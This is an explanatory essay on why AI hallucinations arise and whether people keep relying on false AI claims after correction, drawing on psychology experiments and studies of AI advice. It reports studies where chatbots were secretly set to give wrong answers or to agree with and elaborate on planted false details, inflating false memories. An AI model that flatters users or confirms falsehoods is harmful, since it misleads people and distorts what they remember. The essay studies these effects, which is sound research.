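# Do false AI claims persist after correction, and does self-checking prevent them?

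## What does it mean for a false AI claim to persist?

A false AI claim persists to the extent that it keeps having effects after someone corrects it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce statements that are untrue or have no source, usually worded as confidently as true ones. These statements are usually called hallucinations or, more plainly, false claims. Many do no damage because nobody acts on them, but others shape a decision or end up in a document, a database or another program's notes. A later correction may miss some of those places, and it may only partly work in the places it reaches.

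To limit the damage from a false claim, somebody can correct it after people have read it, or the AI system can check its answer before anyone reads it. Psychologists have studied corrections for decades, mostly with made-up news stories. Research on models that check their own answers is much newer.

### How a model comes to write something false

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The standard objective, given in *PretrainRL* (2026), is to minimise the sum of −log P(next token | all earlier tokens) over the training text. The lower the probability the model gave the actual next token, the larger the penalty.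 The sum does not measure whether the text is true. When the model lacks the answer to a question, the most probable continuation is still what *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls "a fluent and confident-looking answer".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain false claims by the kind of fact involved. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. When they asked an open-weight model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, it gave three different dates, none in the right season. Kalai and colleagues reject the explanation that models make such errors because they write one word at a time, since people also produce speech one word at a time. Models can also plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the company's model Claude choosing a rhyme before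 writing the line that leads to it.

In a later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put this into a theorem. Any language model can double as a crude sorter of statements: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. Now test the sorter on an even mix of valid statements and errors. If it sorts badly, the model must also write badly:

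error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the sorter − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to the statements the sorter accepts. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A rule of thumb derived in a simplified setting is that, on facts without a pattern, a pretrained model's rate of false claims is at least about the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. All this holds even if the training text contains no errors, although real training text does contain some.

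Developers then train the model further, which removes many false claims. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because of how the field grades models. Most standard tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would score an average of 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by declining to answer, and guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would score an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so declining would be better. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). Developers choose between models and training methods partly by test scores, so a scoring rule that rewards guessing favours models that guess when unsure. *Deep Learning for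 Physicists* adds that training on human preferences can push a model towards what people want to hear.

Anthropic has also traced one way the error arises inside a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, and an internal signal for familiar names switched that refusal off. When a name was familiar but the model had no other information about the person, the signal could still switch off the refusal, and the model made up details.

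### Context, retrieval and memory

A model's context is the text it reads when producing its next words. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* counts the developer's instructions, outside data and the message history as part of it. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) notes that tool results and the model's own reasoning also accumulate there. Because the message history includes the model's earlier answers, a false claim in its third reply is in its context when it writes the fourth.

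Context has a maximum length, called the context window, and developers have several ways to work around this limit. Retrieval searches an outside source, such as the web or a company's files, and places the passages it finds into the context. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary. AI agents, which are models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task, often also have a memory, made up of notes that the agent stores outside its context and retrieves in later tasks. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes memory from one-off retrieval because the system updates, compresses and forgets what it wrote.

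Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as a loop in which the agent writes a note, manages the store, reads from it, acts on what it read, and writes again about the result. One bad note can therefore affect many later steps. Agents also condense individual events into general rules. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format three times, and the agent stores the rule that this user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. A derived claim is a conclusion drawn from an earlier claim and stored separately, so it remains when the original is deleted.

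### One wrong answer, from draft to correction

Suppose Corvatine is a heart drug and Selmoxin is an antibiotic (both are fictional). Selmoxin slows the breakdown of Corvatine, so a patient taking both needs half the usual dose of Corvatine. A woman whose father takes Corvatine asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether he can also take Selmoxin.

The model drafts an answer saying yes, there is no known interaction. Perhaps only one obscure article in the training text described the interaction, while reassuring sentences about antibiotics were common. If the system does not check the draft, or the check misses the error, the answer appears on the screen and the father takes both drugs at full dose. When he feels dizzy, his daughter blames the heat. She forwards the chatbot's answer to her brother. The chatbot saves a note that the combination is fine, and later condenses it, with other notes, into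 the rule that Corvatine goes well with antibiotics. A week later, a pharmacist spots the mistake and the company writes to the daughter.

| Stage | What happens | What can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The model writes "no known interaction" | Better training; retrieving the drug's label before writing |
| Possibly checked | The system assesses the draft | Self-checking, a second model, a database lookup; revising or abstaining |
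| Delivered | The daughter reads it | A warning or a stated level of confidence beside the answer |
| Relied on | The father takes the full dose | The reader's own check, or a question to a pharmacist |
| Copied elsewhere | A forwarded message, a stored note, a general rule | Tracing the copies; editing or deleting the notes |
| Corrected | The company writes to her | A retraction or a debunking |

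A retraction, such as "Please disregard our answer about Selmoxin," only withdraws the claim. A debunking also explains why the claim was wrong or what is true instead, as in "Selmoxin slows the breakdown of Corvatine, so the dose must be halved." Correcting the agent's notes means changing files. Anthropic's memory tool for developers, for instance, lets Claude update and delete the files it has written, but someone or something first has to find the files that contain the false claim.

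Self-checking is any step in which a model assesses its own answer before the user receives it, while a correction comes afterward. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple version of self-checking in which the model writes two independent answers and then judges whether they are consistent. The system gives the first answer if they are and abstains if they are not. Many chatbots display words as the model produces them. If such a chatbot says three lines later that it was wrong, that is a correction, because the user has already read the mistake.

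A successful check leaves no false claim to correct. But it has to work before anyone has complained, often without new evidence, and it can make a correct answer wrong or withhold it. People who write corrections usually have better information, but their corrections have to reach everyone who needs them and work once they do. The total remaining effect is the number of false claims that pass the check multiplied by the share of each claim's effect that remains after correction. Suppose a chatbot produces 50 false answers and a check stops 20. If corrections reach every reader of the other 30 and remove 60% of each claim's effect, the remaining effect equals that of 12 uncorrected false claims. If corrections reach only half the readers, it equals that of 21. Without the check, the figures would be 20 and 35.

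### Four things that can outlast a correction

Belief in the claim is the obvious one. Ask the daughter whether Corvatine and Selmoxin interact, and see whether she still says no.

She may answer that question correctly but still rely on the claim in her reasoning. For example, when a doctor asks what might explain the dizziness, she may not think of the two drugs. Psychologists call it the continued influence effect when people keep reasoning from information they have seen corrected, and their experiments include indirect questions to detect it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) describes a widely used story about a warehouse fire. Readers say what could have caused the explosions, and researchers count the answers that draw on the withdrawn cause. The word "belief" fits language models awkwardly, but researchers can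 apply the same two tests by asking a model about the claim directly and then giving it a task whose answer depends on the claim.

Conclusions drawn from a false claim can persist after a person or chatbot has stopped believing and using the claim itself. The daughter concluded that her father cannot stand hot weather. She may go on thinking so, because the company's letter did not mention the weather and she may not remember what led her to that conclusion. The chatbot's rule about antibiotics may persist for the same reasons.

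Copies of a false claim can persist even if no one believes it. A correction can completely change the daughter's mind without changing any of the copies. The forwarded message is still on the brother's phone, and the stored note is still there for the next customer with a heart condition.

### Measuring what remains

Researchers can't observe what someone who read a false claim would have thought without it, so they test whether the claim still has influence by comparing groups. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) outlines the standard design, in which all participants read a report of the same event. One group's version never contains the false claim, another's contains it uncorrected, and another's contains it with a later correction. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects. *Did he or didn't he?*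 (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study impressions of a person. Some participants read that a man called John had an affair with his best friend's wife, while the comparison group read that he could not pronounce the dishes on a restaurant menu.

Everyone then answers the same questions, and each participant gets a score for how far the answers rely on the false claim. Let N be the mean score of the group with no false claim, M the mean with the claim uncorrected, and C the mean with the claim corrected. The residual share is

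(C − N)/(M − N)

The share is the effect that remains after the correction divided by the claim's whole effect. A share of 0 means the correction returned people to where they would have been without the claim, and a share of 1 means the correction did nothing.

Suppose we ask ten questions about the father's treatment and count the answers that treat the two drugs as safe together. The count is 2 without the false claim (N), 7 with it (M) and 4 after the correction (C). The claim raised the count by 5, and 2 of that increase remains after the correction, so the residual share is 2/5, or 40%.

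Without a group that never saw the claim, researchers can show that a correction helps but cannot measure continued influence. They would know that the correction lowered the score from 7 to 4, but not how much of the remaining 4 came from the claim, because many people assume that two common medicines are safe together without a chatbot telling them so. If N, the missing group's score, would have been 4, the correction worked perfectly and the residual share is 0. If N would have been 0, the residual share is 4/7, or 57%. The exception is a claim so specific that nobody would think of it unprompted. Connor Desai and Reimers left the group out of their warehouse-fire experiments for this reason, since few readers would think of gas cylinders by themselves. They did add a group that saw the correction without the original claim, because a correction usually repeats what it denies and could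 plant the idea itself.

Leaving out the uncorrected group causes a different problem, because the study can then show that some of the claim's influence continues but not how much of the original effect remains. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes a two-group design of this kind, which compares corrected readers with readers who never saw the claim. If N = 2 for readers who never saw the claim and C = 4 for corrected readers, the share that remains depends on M, the missing value for uncorrected readers. The correction achieved nothing if M would have been 4, but removed three quarters of the effect if M would have been 10.

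The residual share can mislead even when a study has all three groups. If the claim had little effect to begin with, M − N is small and chance differences can change the share a lot. With N = 2 and M = 2.4, for example, moving C from 2.2 to 2.4 raises the share from 50% to 100%. The share also depends on what is measured, since measures of belief and indirect reasoning can give different figures for the same people. Zero is the right target only for a retraction. A debunking also teaches people that the drugs do interact, which most people in the group with no claim don't know, so a fully successful debunking should bring C below N and make the share negative.

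It can be reasonable to keep some belief in a claim after a correction. If an anonymous commenter had contradicted the chatbot, the daughter would have had reason to keep some of her belief, because the commenter might have been wrong. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025), in *Retractions*, warn that some of what earlier experiments counted as continued influence could be sensible updating. Their experiment removes this ambiguity by using coloured balls instead of news. Participants see balls drawn from a box and estimate the colour of one ball, the "truth ball". Later they may learn that an earlier draw was noise. The researchers know exactly how much that message should change the estimate, so they can compare each answer with the correct one.

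## Why do people keep using information they know was corrected?

Forgetting the correction explains little of why people keep using corrected information. In Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's 1988 experiment with the warehouse-fire story, about 30% of participants kept relying on the withdrawn claim. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, note that 97% of those people could recall the correction.

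Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened, and they keep using the false claim to fill it. The other is that people recall the claim without recalling the correction. A third possibility is that people have good reasons to doubt whoever is correcting them, in which case they may not be making a mistake.

### The warehouse fire

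In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) used the story in a series of experiments on where the effect comes from. Two earlier conference papers describe versions of these experiments in detail. In one of them, *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, and told them not to turn back.

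A stationery warehouse is on fire, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet. In message 5, a police investigator called Lucas passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Other messages describe thick, oily smoke, several explosions, and two firefighters in hospital after breathing toxic fumes. In a second message, Lucas says the closet was empty. One group of students read this correction right after the claim, and another read it near the end, in message 12. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty and never heard about paint or gas.

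The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions covered facts from the messages. Ten more required an inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" The last two were about whether the students had noticed any corrections or contradictions. A scorer who did not know each student's group counted the inferences consistent with paint and gas having been stored carelessly.

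The control group made 1.3 such inferences on average, compared with 3.5 in the group with the late correction and 4.0 in the group with the immediate correction. The difference between the two correction groups was small enough to be due to chance. Every student in the late group recalled the correction, as did 91% of the immediate group. Excluding the few who did not recall it left the pattern unchanged.

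The immediate group's result is surprising because these students had almost no time to draw conclusions from the claim before it was corrected, and they read about the smoke and explosions only afterwards. Most of their inferences probably came from going back to a claim they already knew was withdrawn. Many psychologists had instead thought of continued influence as an editing problem, in which people can't track down all the conclusions they drew before the correction. The daughter who decided that her father cannot stand the heat has this problem.

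People keep using a claim that explains something, and just having the idea in memory is not enough. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested 61 more students to see whether any mention of paint and gas would have the same effect. Some read that the closet was empty and that a store across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. When asked, 80% of this group remembered what the store sold, but they made only 1.1 inferences about such materials. Students who read that the closet held these materials made 3.9 without a correction and 3.4 with one.

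In the same experiment, students' use of the corrected information depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas.

### A gap in the story or a failure to remember

According to the mental-model account, readers build a picture of the situation as a story unfolds, including causes, consequences and their own guesses. Psychologists call this picture a situation model. In the warehouse story, the closet full of paint and gas explains the smoke, the explosions and the fumes. When the correction removes the closet, readers are left without a cause for them. On this account, people find that gap uncomfortable and would rather keep a complete picture they know is wrong than accept an accurate one with a piece missing.

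On the retrieval account, readers store both the claim and the correction. When they later answer a question, the claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. The high recall rates in the warehouse experiments don't refute this account, because someone can remember a correction when asked about it directly and still not think of it when asked about the explosions.

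The two accounts make different predictions. If people keep using a corrected claim because removing it leaves a gap in the story, claims central to the story should be harder to correct than side details, and supplying a new cause should help a lot. If the problem is retrieval, people should rely on the claim more when it is more familiar or the correction is harder to remember. Researchers have found evidence for all of these predictions, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

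Studies of this question have produced conflicting results. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) describes a brain-imaging study that found unusual activity in regions that help to combine information when people read a retraction, but not when they later answered questions. This favours the mental-model account. A follow-up study did not find the difference during reading, and its results favoured the retrieval account instead.

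Sanderson and colleagues then tried moving people between rooms. Walking through a doorway tends to make memories from the previous room harder to recall. If readers must combine a correction with the original claim, reading the two in different rooms should make the correction less effective. In the first experiment, with 112 students and real rooms, the move made no difference. In a second experiment with virtual rooms, the correction worked better after a move, contrary to the prediction, possibly because the move made the correction easier to recall than the claim.

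### Looking at the reader's picture directly

Unlike these studies, *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) measured the situation model itself, in 435 people in the UK. Its story is about a waterworks that shuts down because of dead fish in the river. One man says a pharmaceutical company illegally dumped toxic waste. Later, another man says that there is no evidence of this and that the factory complied with all standards.

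Each man was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread false information. Half the readers learned this just before they read the man's statement, and the other half learned it only after they had read the statement and answered questions about it.

Those questions were the new part. After the claim, and again after the correction, readers answered nine questions about the situation, such as the health risk of drinking the water. Readers could mention the dumping in their answers but did not have to. Trained raters judged how closely each open answer fitted the claim. After 45 minutes of other tasks, the readers rated statements such as "The riverside pharmaceutical company should take responsibility for the incident."

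By then, everyone had been told who the sources were. If people work out their answers at the end from what they can recall, a source's reputation should affect those answers whether they learned it early or late. If they rely on the understanding they formed while reading, the reputation should matter only if they learned it early enough to shape that understanding.

The credibility of the sources mattered only when readers learned early who they were. In that group, a more credible source for the claim raised final agreement with it (a standardised effect of 0.35, where 0 is no effect), and a more credible corrector lowered agreement by about as much (−0.32). Both effects were close to zero in the group that learned the sources late. In both groups, readers' mental pictures after the correction also predicted their final answers. This is the best direct evidence so far for the mental-model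 account, and it rules out an account based purely on retrieval, unless the late group failed to remember the sources. Hey and colleagues think that unlikely but did not test it.

Some of the results fit the mental-model account less well. Only about a quarter of the corrector's effect came through readers' updated picture of events, and the account does not explain the rest. Among readers who knew the sources early, the picture from before the correction predicted the final answers about as strongly as the updated one. The correction seems to have added a second version of events and left the old one available. If so, retrieval also matters, because people with two versions in memory can draw on either. The experiment had no groups without the claim or without the correction, so it shows what drives the claim's remaining influence but cannot measure what share of the original influence remained.

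### Perhaps the readers are right

A reader of the warehouse story might reasonably keep wondering whether the closet was really empty. The investigator who says it was empty is the same one who passed on the reports that it held paint and gas, and he does not explain the mistake. The fire still produced oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas would explain better than envelopes and pencils.

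Doubt about a correction can justify some continued belief in the original claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a warehouse closet contains gas cylinders. A source that is right 80% of the time then says it does, which multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and raises the chance to 31%. If an equally reliable source denies it, the odds fall by the same factor and the chance returns to 10%. But if the second source is right only 60% of the time, the odds fall by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the chance ends up at 23%. The residual share is then (23 − 10)/(31 − 10), or about 62%, even though the reader has weighed both sources correctly.

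The credibility effects that Hey and colleagues found are what we would expect if people reason roughly like this. It is harder to show that doubt explains most of continued influence. A bare correction does not tell readers why anyone made the false claim, so they may not know which message to trust. Connor Desai and Reimers tested this in 2022 with 365 people, using a version of the warehouse story whose other details were fairly neutral about the cause. Some corrections said only that the claim was false, while others added that it was an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. All the corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but adding an explanation had no detectable extra benefit. It should have helped if readers were mainly puzzled about why the claim was made, though they could still have doubted the correction for other reasons.

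### Retractions are hard to reason from

The coloured-ball experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues removes such doubts, because its rules guarantee that every retraction is true. Participants have to estimate the colour of a truth ball, which is equally likely to be yellow or blue. The truth ball is in a box with four noise balls, two of each colour, and every ball drawn goes back in.

The chance of drawing yellow is 3/5 if the truth ball is yellow and 2/5 if it is blue. A yellow draw therefore multiplies the odds on yellow by 1.5 and should raise a participant's estimate from 50% to 60%. If the participant then learns that the draw was a noise ball, the estimate should return to 50%. It should also return to 50% if, instead of that message, the next draw is blue. The retraction and the blue draw carry the same amount of information, so they should change people's minds equally.

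Among the 366 people who took the main version of the experiment, new draws moved beliefs by about the right amount, 7.4 percentage points on average. Retractions moved them 3.7 points less, or about half as far. Forgetting is a poor explanation, because the earlier draws stayed on the screen. The task also had no story in which a retraction could leave a gap. In another version, the researchers added that a noise ball gives no information about the truth ball and that "you should ignore that you have seen it", but this made no significant difference.

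Gonçalves and colleagues think people keep using retracted information because a retraction is indirect evidence. A blue ball is evidence about the truth ball by itself, but to use the news that an earlier draw was noise, you have to combine it with the colour of that draw and work out what you would have thought without it. People took longer over retractions than over equivalent new draws, and their answers were less accurate. When the retraction concerned the latest draw, they could return to their previous answer, and the shortfall dropped to between 35% and 40%.

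So some continued influence would probably remain even if people remembered and fully trusted every correction. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect in ordinary stories arises this way. It does suggest that a correction should contain new evidence where possible, because a debunking gives the daughter information about the drugs, while a bare retraction leaves her to work out what she would have believed if she had never heard the claim.

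### Giving people another explanation

Johnson and Seifert tested with 81 students whether a replacement cause makes a correction more effective. After the correction, some students read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which suggested arson. Others read only the correction. The baseline group read about the rags but never about paint or gas. The table gives the average number of inferences that fit the paint and gas explanation, and of direct mentions of paint and gas that did not acknowledge the correction. The residual shares are calculated from these averages.

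| What students read | Inferences | Residual share | Direct mentions | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arson evidence, no claim | 2.10 | | 0.29 | |
| Claim, no correction | 4.32 | | 3.47 | |
| Claim, bare retraction | 4.14 | 92% | 3.71 | 108% |
| Claim, retraction and arson evidence | 2.60 | 23% | 3.25 | 93% |

The bare retraction had almost no effect. Also mentioning arson removed about three quarters of the claim's effect on inferences, although the students still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as they would have without a correction. These estimates are rough because each group had only about 20 students, and the bare-retraction group never read about arson, so the baseline does not match that group exactly.

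Later work by Kan and colleagues supports the main finding. Across three studies using two measures, an alternative explanation consistently reduced continued influence. In some conditions, people who received a correction that both named the false claim and supplied an alternative relied on the claim no more than people who had never seen it. Kan and colleagues add that corrections rarely work this completely in other studies.

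The mental-model account explains this neatly, since the new cause fills the gap. The retrieval account could also explain it, because arson gives people another answer to retrieve, one that competes with the paint and gas. The reason for this well-established benefit is still uncertain.

Chan and colleagues (2017) and Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) each published a meta-analysis of the wider evidence, which covers advertising and scientific retractions as well as news stories. Both teams found that corrections do not fully correct beliefs, and their results support including an alternative explanation in a correction.

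### Where the effect is weak or absent

Continued influence is less consistent when the claim is about a person's character. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments on people's impressions of a man named John, each with a different damaging claim among 27 statements about him. The retracted claim still affected people's impressions in one experiment, but they discounted it completely in the other two. Earlier results are also mixed. Readers fully discounted a claim that a fictional student had slapped his girlfriend once they learned it was false, but a withdrawn diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to harm people's judgements of a patient.

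The mental-model account offers a possible explanation. A list of unrelated things that John did doesn't form a story, so removing one leaves no gap, while a diagnosis may fit what people already believe about mental illness. However, Mickelberg and colleagues deliberately added details that fitted the damaging claims, such as John and his wife meeting with a marriage therapist in the experiment about his supposed affair. These details did not reliably produce the effect.

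Even for events, much of the evidence comes from a few stories. Connor Desai and Reimers found a much weaker effect with a new story about a van crash, which had the same structure as the warehouse fire story. The 92% residual share for the closet full of paint in the warehouse story is therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot's false answer about two drugs would still influence people after correction.

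Corrections rarely make things worse. In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported a backfire effect, in which people believed a claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq more strongly after a correction. Gonçalves and colleagues note that later studies have mostly not replicated it. Fear of backfiring is therefore a weak reason to avoid repeating a false claim while correcting it. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found that repeating the claim made no difference, and Ecker and colleagues found in a 2017 experiment that it helped. The pharmacy's letter should say plainly that the chatbot told the daughter there was no known interaction, that this was wrong, and that the two drugs together may have made her father dizzy.

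## How far do people rely on AI claims before any correction?

A correction can only remove an effect that the false claim already had. In recent experiments with AI advice, that effect (M − N in the formula for the residual share) was large, even when people were free to ignore the advice.

### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always gets these questions wrong.

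In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask it. In three later experiments, among participants with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27% to 9%. One of those experiments also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Many people must have dropped answers they knew or could have worked out in favour of the AI's, because their number of right answers fell by two thirds. If they had used the AI only for questions they would otherwise have skipped, they would still have got about 27% right. People also relied on the AI without having to seek its advice. When its answer appeared automatically beside each question, they declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% without it.

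Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions because the model fails on them, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed to identify the car that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

Using bad advice separates the effect of having an answer from the effect of having a good one. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. That goes too far in one respect, because the participants didn't know that the questions were chosen to put the AI at a disadvantage. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to trust it about a turtle. The experiments do show how readily people accept a false claim they are given, and how sure they then feel. No one has yet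 tested whether "I don't know" answers would disappear as completely with an AI that is usually right.

### Following wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but the answer is five.

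Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 worked alone and 238 could open a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice.

Those percentages cover only trials in which the person opened the chatbot, which Shaw and Nave call chat-engaged trials. A trial is one person working on one puzzle. When wrong advice was available, people opened the chatbot on 52.8% of trials and followed the advice on 79.8% of those, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all trials where it was available.

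Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones most likely to occur to them anyway. Comparing accuracy avoids this problem:

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Right advice available | 71.0% |
| Wrong advice available | 31.5% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, including trials where they never looked at it. If unseen advice had no effect, the reduction was about 27 points (14.3/0.528) when they did look. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 points, so on these puzzles an AI that was right only 40% of the time would have helped slightly overall.

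People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half the advice was wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

### After the AI has gone

People can keep making an AI's mistake after the AI stops advising them. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue. For half the participants, a sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. Some participants saw a simulated AI's recommendation above each picture. The recommendation was right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells.

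In an experiment with 199 people, those who saw the labels misclassified 35% of these ten pictures, compared with 6% for people working alone. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed more pictures. The group that had seen the labels now misclassified 18%, and the other group 5%. The gap between them had shrunk from 29 to 13 percentage points, about 45% of its original size. In another experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Practicing without the AI first didn't protect people. Participants who began alone misclassified 7% of such pictures, then 37% once the labels appeared.

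Some people also extended the AI's error to cases it had never judged. In the first of these two experiments, people saw five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither diagnosis was correct. Those who had worked with the AI answered in line with its bias on 2.9 of the five on average, compared with 2.2 for those who had not. They seem to have drawn a general rule from the AI's bad recommendations.

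Nobody had told these people that the AI was wrong, so the 45% does not measure what remains after a correction. But 58% of the AI group in the first experiment and 81% of participants in the second said they had noticed mistakes themselves. Vicente and Matute suggest that people either needed time to start looking carefully again or had learned a new way of classifying the pictures. Errors hardly faded in the second experiment, which fits the learning explanation better.

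Chatbots can also change what people remember seeing. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers had parked their car, though they had come on foot. Some people answered on a form, some to a chatbot that only read out the questions, and some to a chatbot that also commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed this last chatbot to agree with people. If someone said there had been a camera, it praised them and elaborated on the car. The rest, a control group, skipped this stage.

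The table shows the average share of the five false details that people later reported as true.

| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot reading a script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues report that the number of false memories in the chatbot group stayed constant over the week. But the control group's errors nearly doubled, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 points. This means about 64% of the chatbot's initial effect remained without any correction. The chatbot group also remained more confident in their false memories than the control group was in theirs.

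An ordinary chatbot would not be instructed to confirm planted details, so these figures are not estimates of everyday harm. However, misleading conversation does seem to distort memory more than misleading text. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it, discuss it with a chatbot, or do neither. A misleading summary produced false memories, and a misleading chatbot produced significantly more.

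### How often people check

Outside the laboratory, few people open the sources behind an AI answer. Pew Research Center analysed browsing data from 900 US adults, 58% of whom made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They also stopped browsing after just over a quarter of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one (Fortune, 2025).

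These numbers measure clicks, which are only a rough guide to trust. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes may reasonably stop at the summary. Google also doesn't show summaries at random, so the searches that produce them may need fewer clicks anyway. Still, hardly anyone opens the link, so hardly anyone will see when a summary misstates its source.

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* examined whether users checked Claude's work within nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026. The Decoder reports that Claude made a product, such as a document or a piece of code, in 12.3% of them. In those conversations, users gave more instructions than in other conversations but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. A finished-looking product may discourage checking, but users may also have tested the code or consulted a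 colleague outside the chat.

Such outside checks are common among people who check at all. When Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude courses how they judge Claude's work, they usually described comparing it with an external source. The biggest barrier was a lack of expertise in the subject. The daughter would face this barrier with the pharmacy chatbot, since she asked about the two drugs because she didn't know the answer. Expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an error, though, and researchers and lawyers have missed invented citations.

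### What changes reliance

Paying people for accuracy helps a little. In some of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one. Declining a question cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. In the first of these experiments, people with the AI got 17% right and declined only 2% of the questions. On those averages, they would lose about 38 cents over six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without the AI. When the researchers repeated the payment rule beside every question, people with the AI declined 8%, up from 2% without payment, but people without the AI declined 41%.

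Shaw and Nave combined payment with immediate feedback on each answer. People who had opened the chatbot then rejected 42% of its wrong answers, up from 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they got better at telling good advice from bad. But payment and feedback improved people's own reasoning too. Accuracy rose from 42% to 64% on a puzzle they had to solve alone, compared with a rise from 31% to 46% on puzzles where wrong advice was available. The gap between the two therefore didn't shrink, and may have grown from 12 to 19 points. Each person had only one puzzle to solve alone, so the apparent growth could be chance.

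In the first puzzle experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In another experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice.

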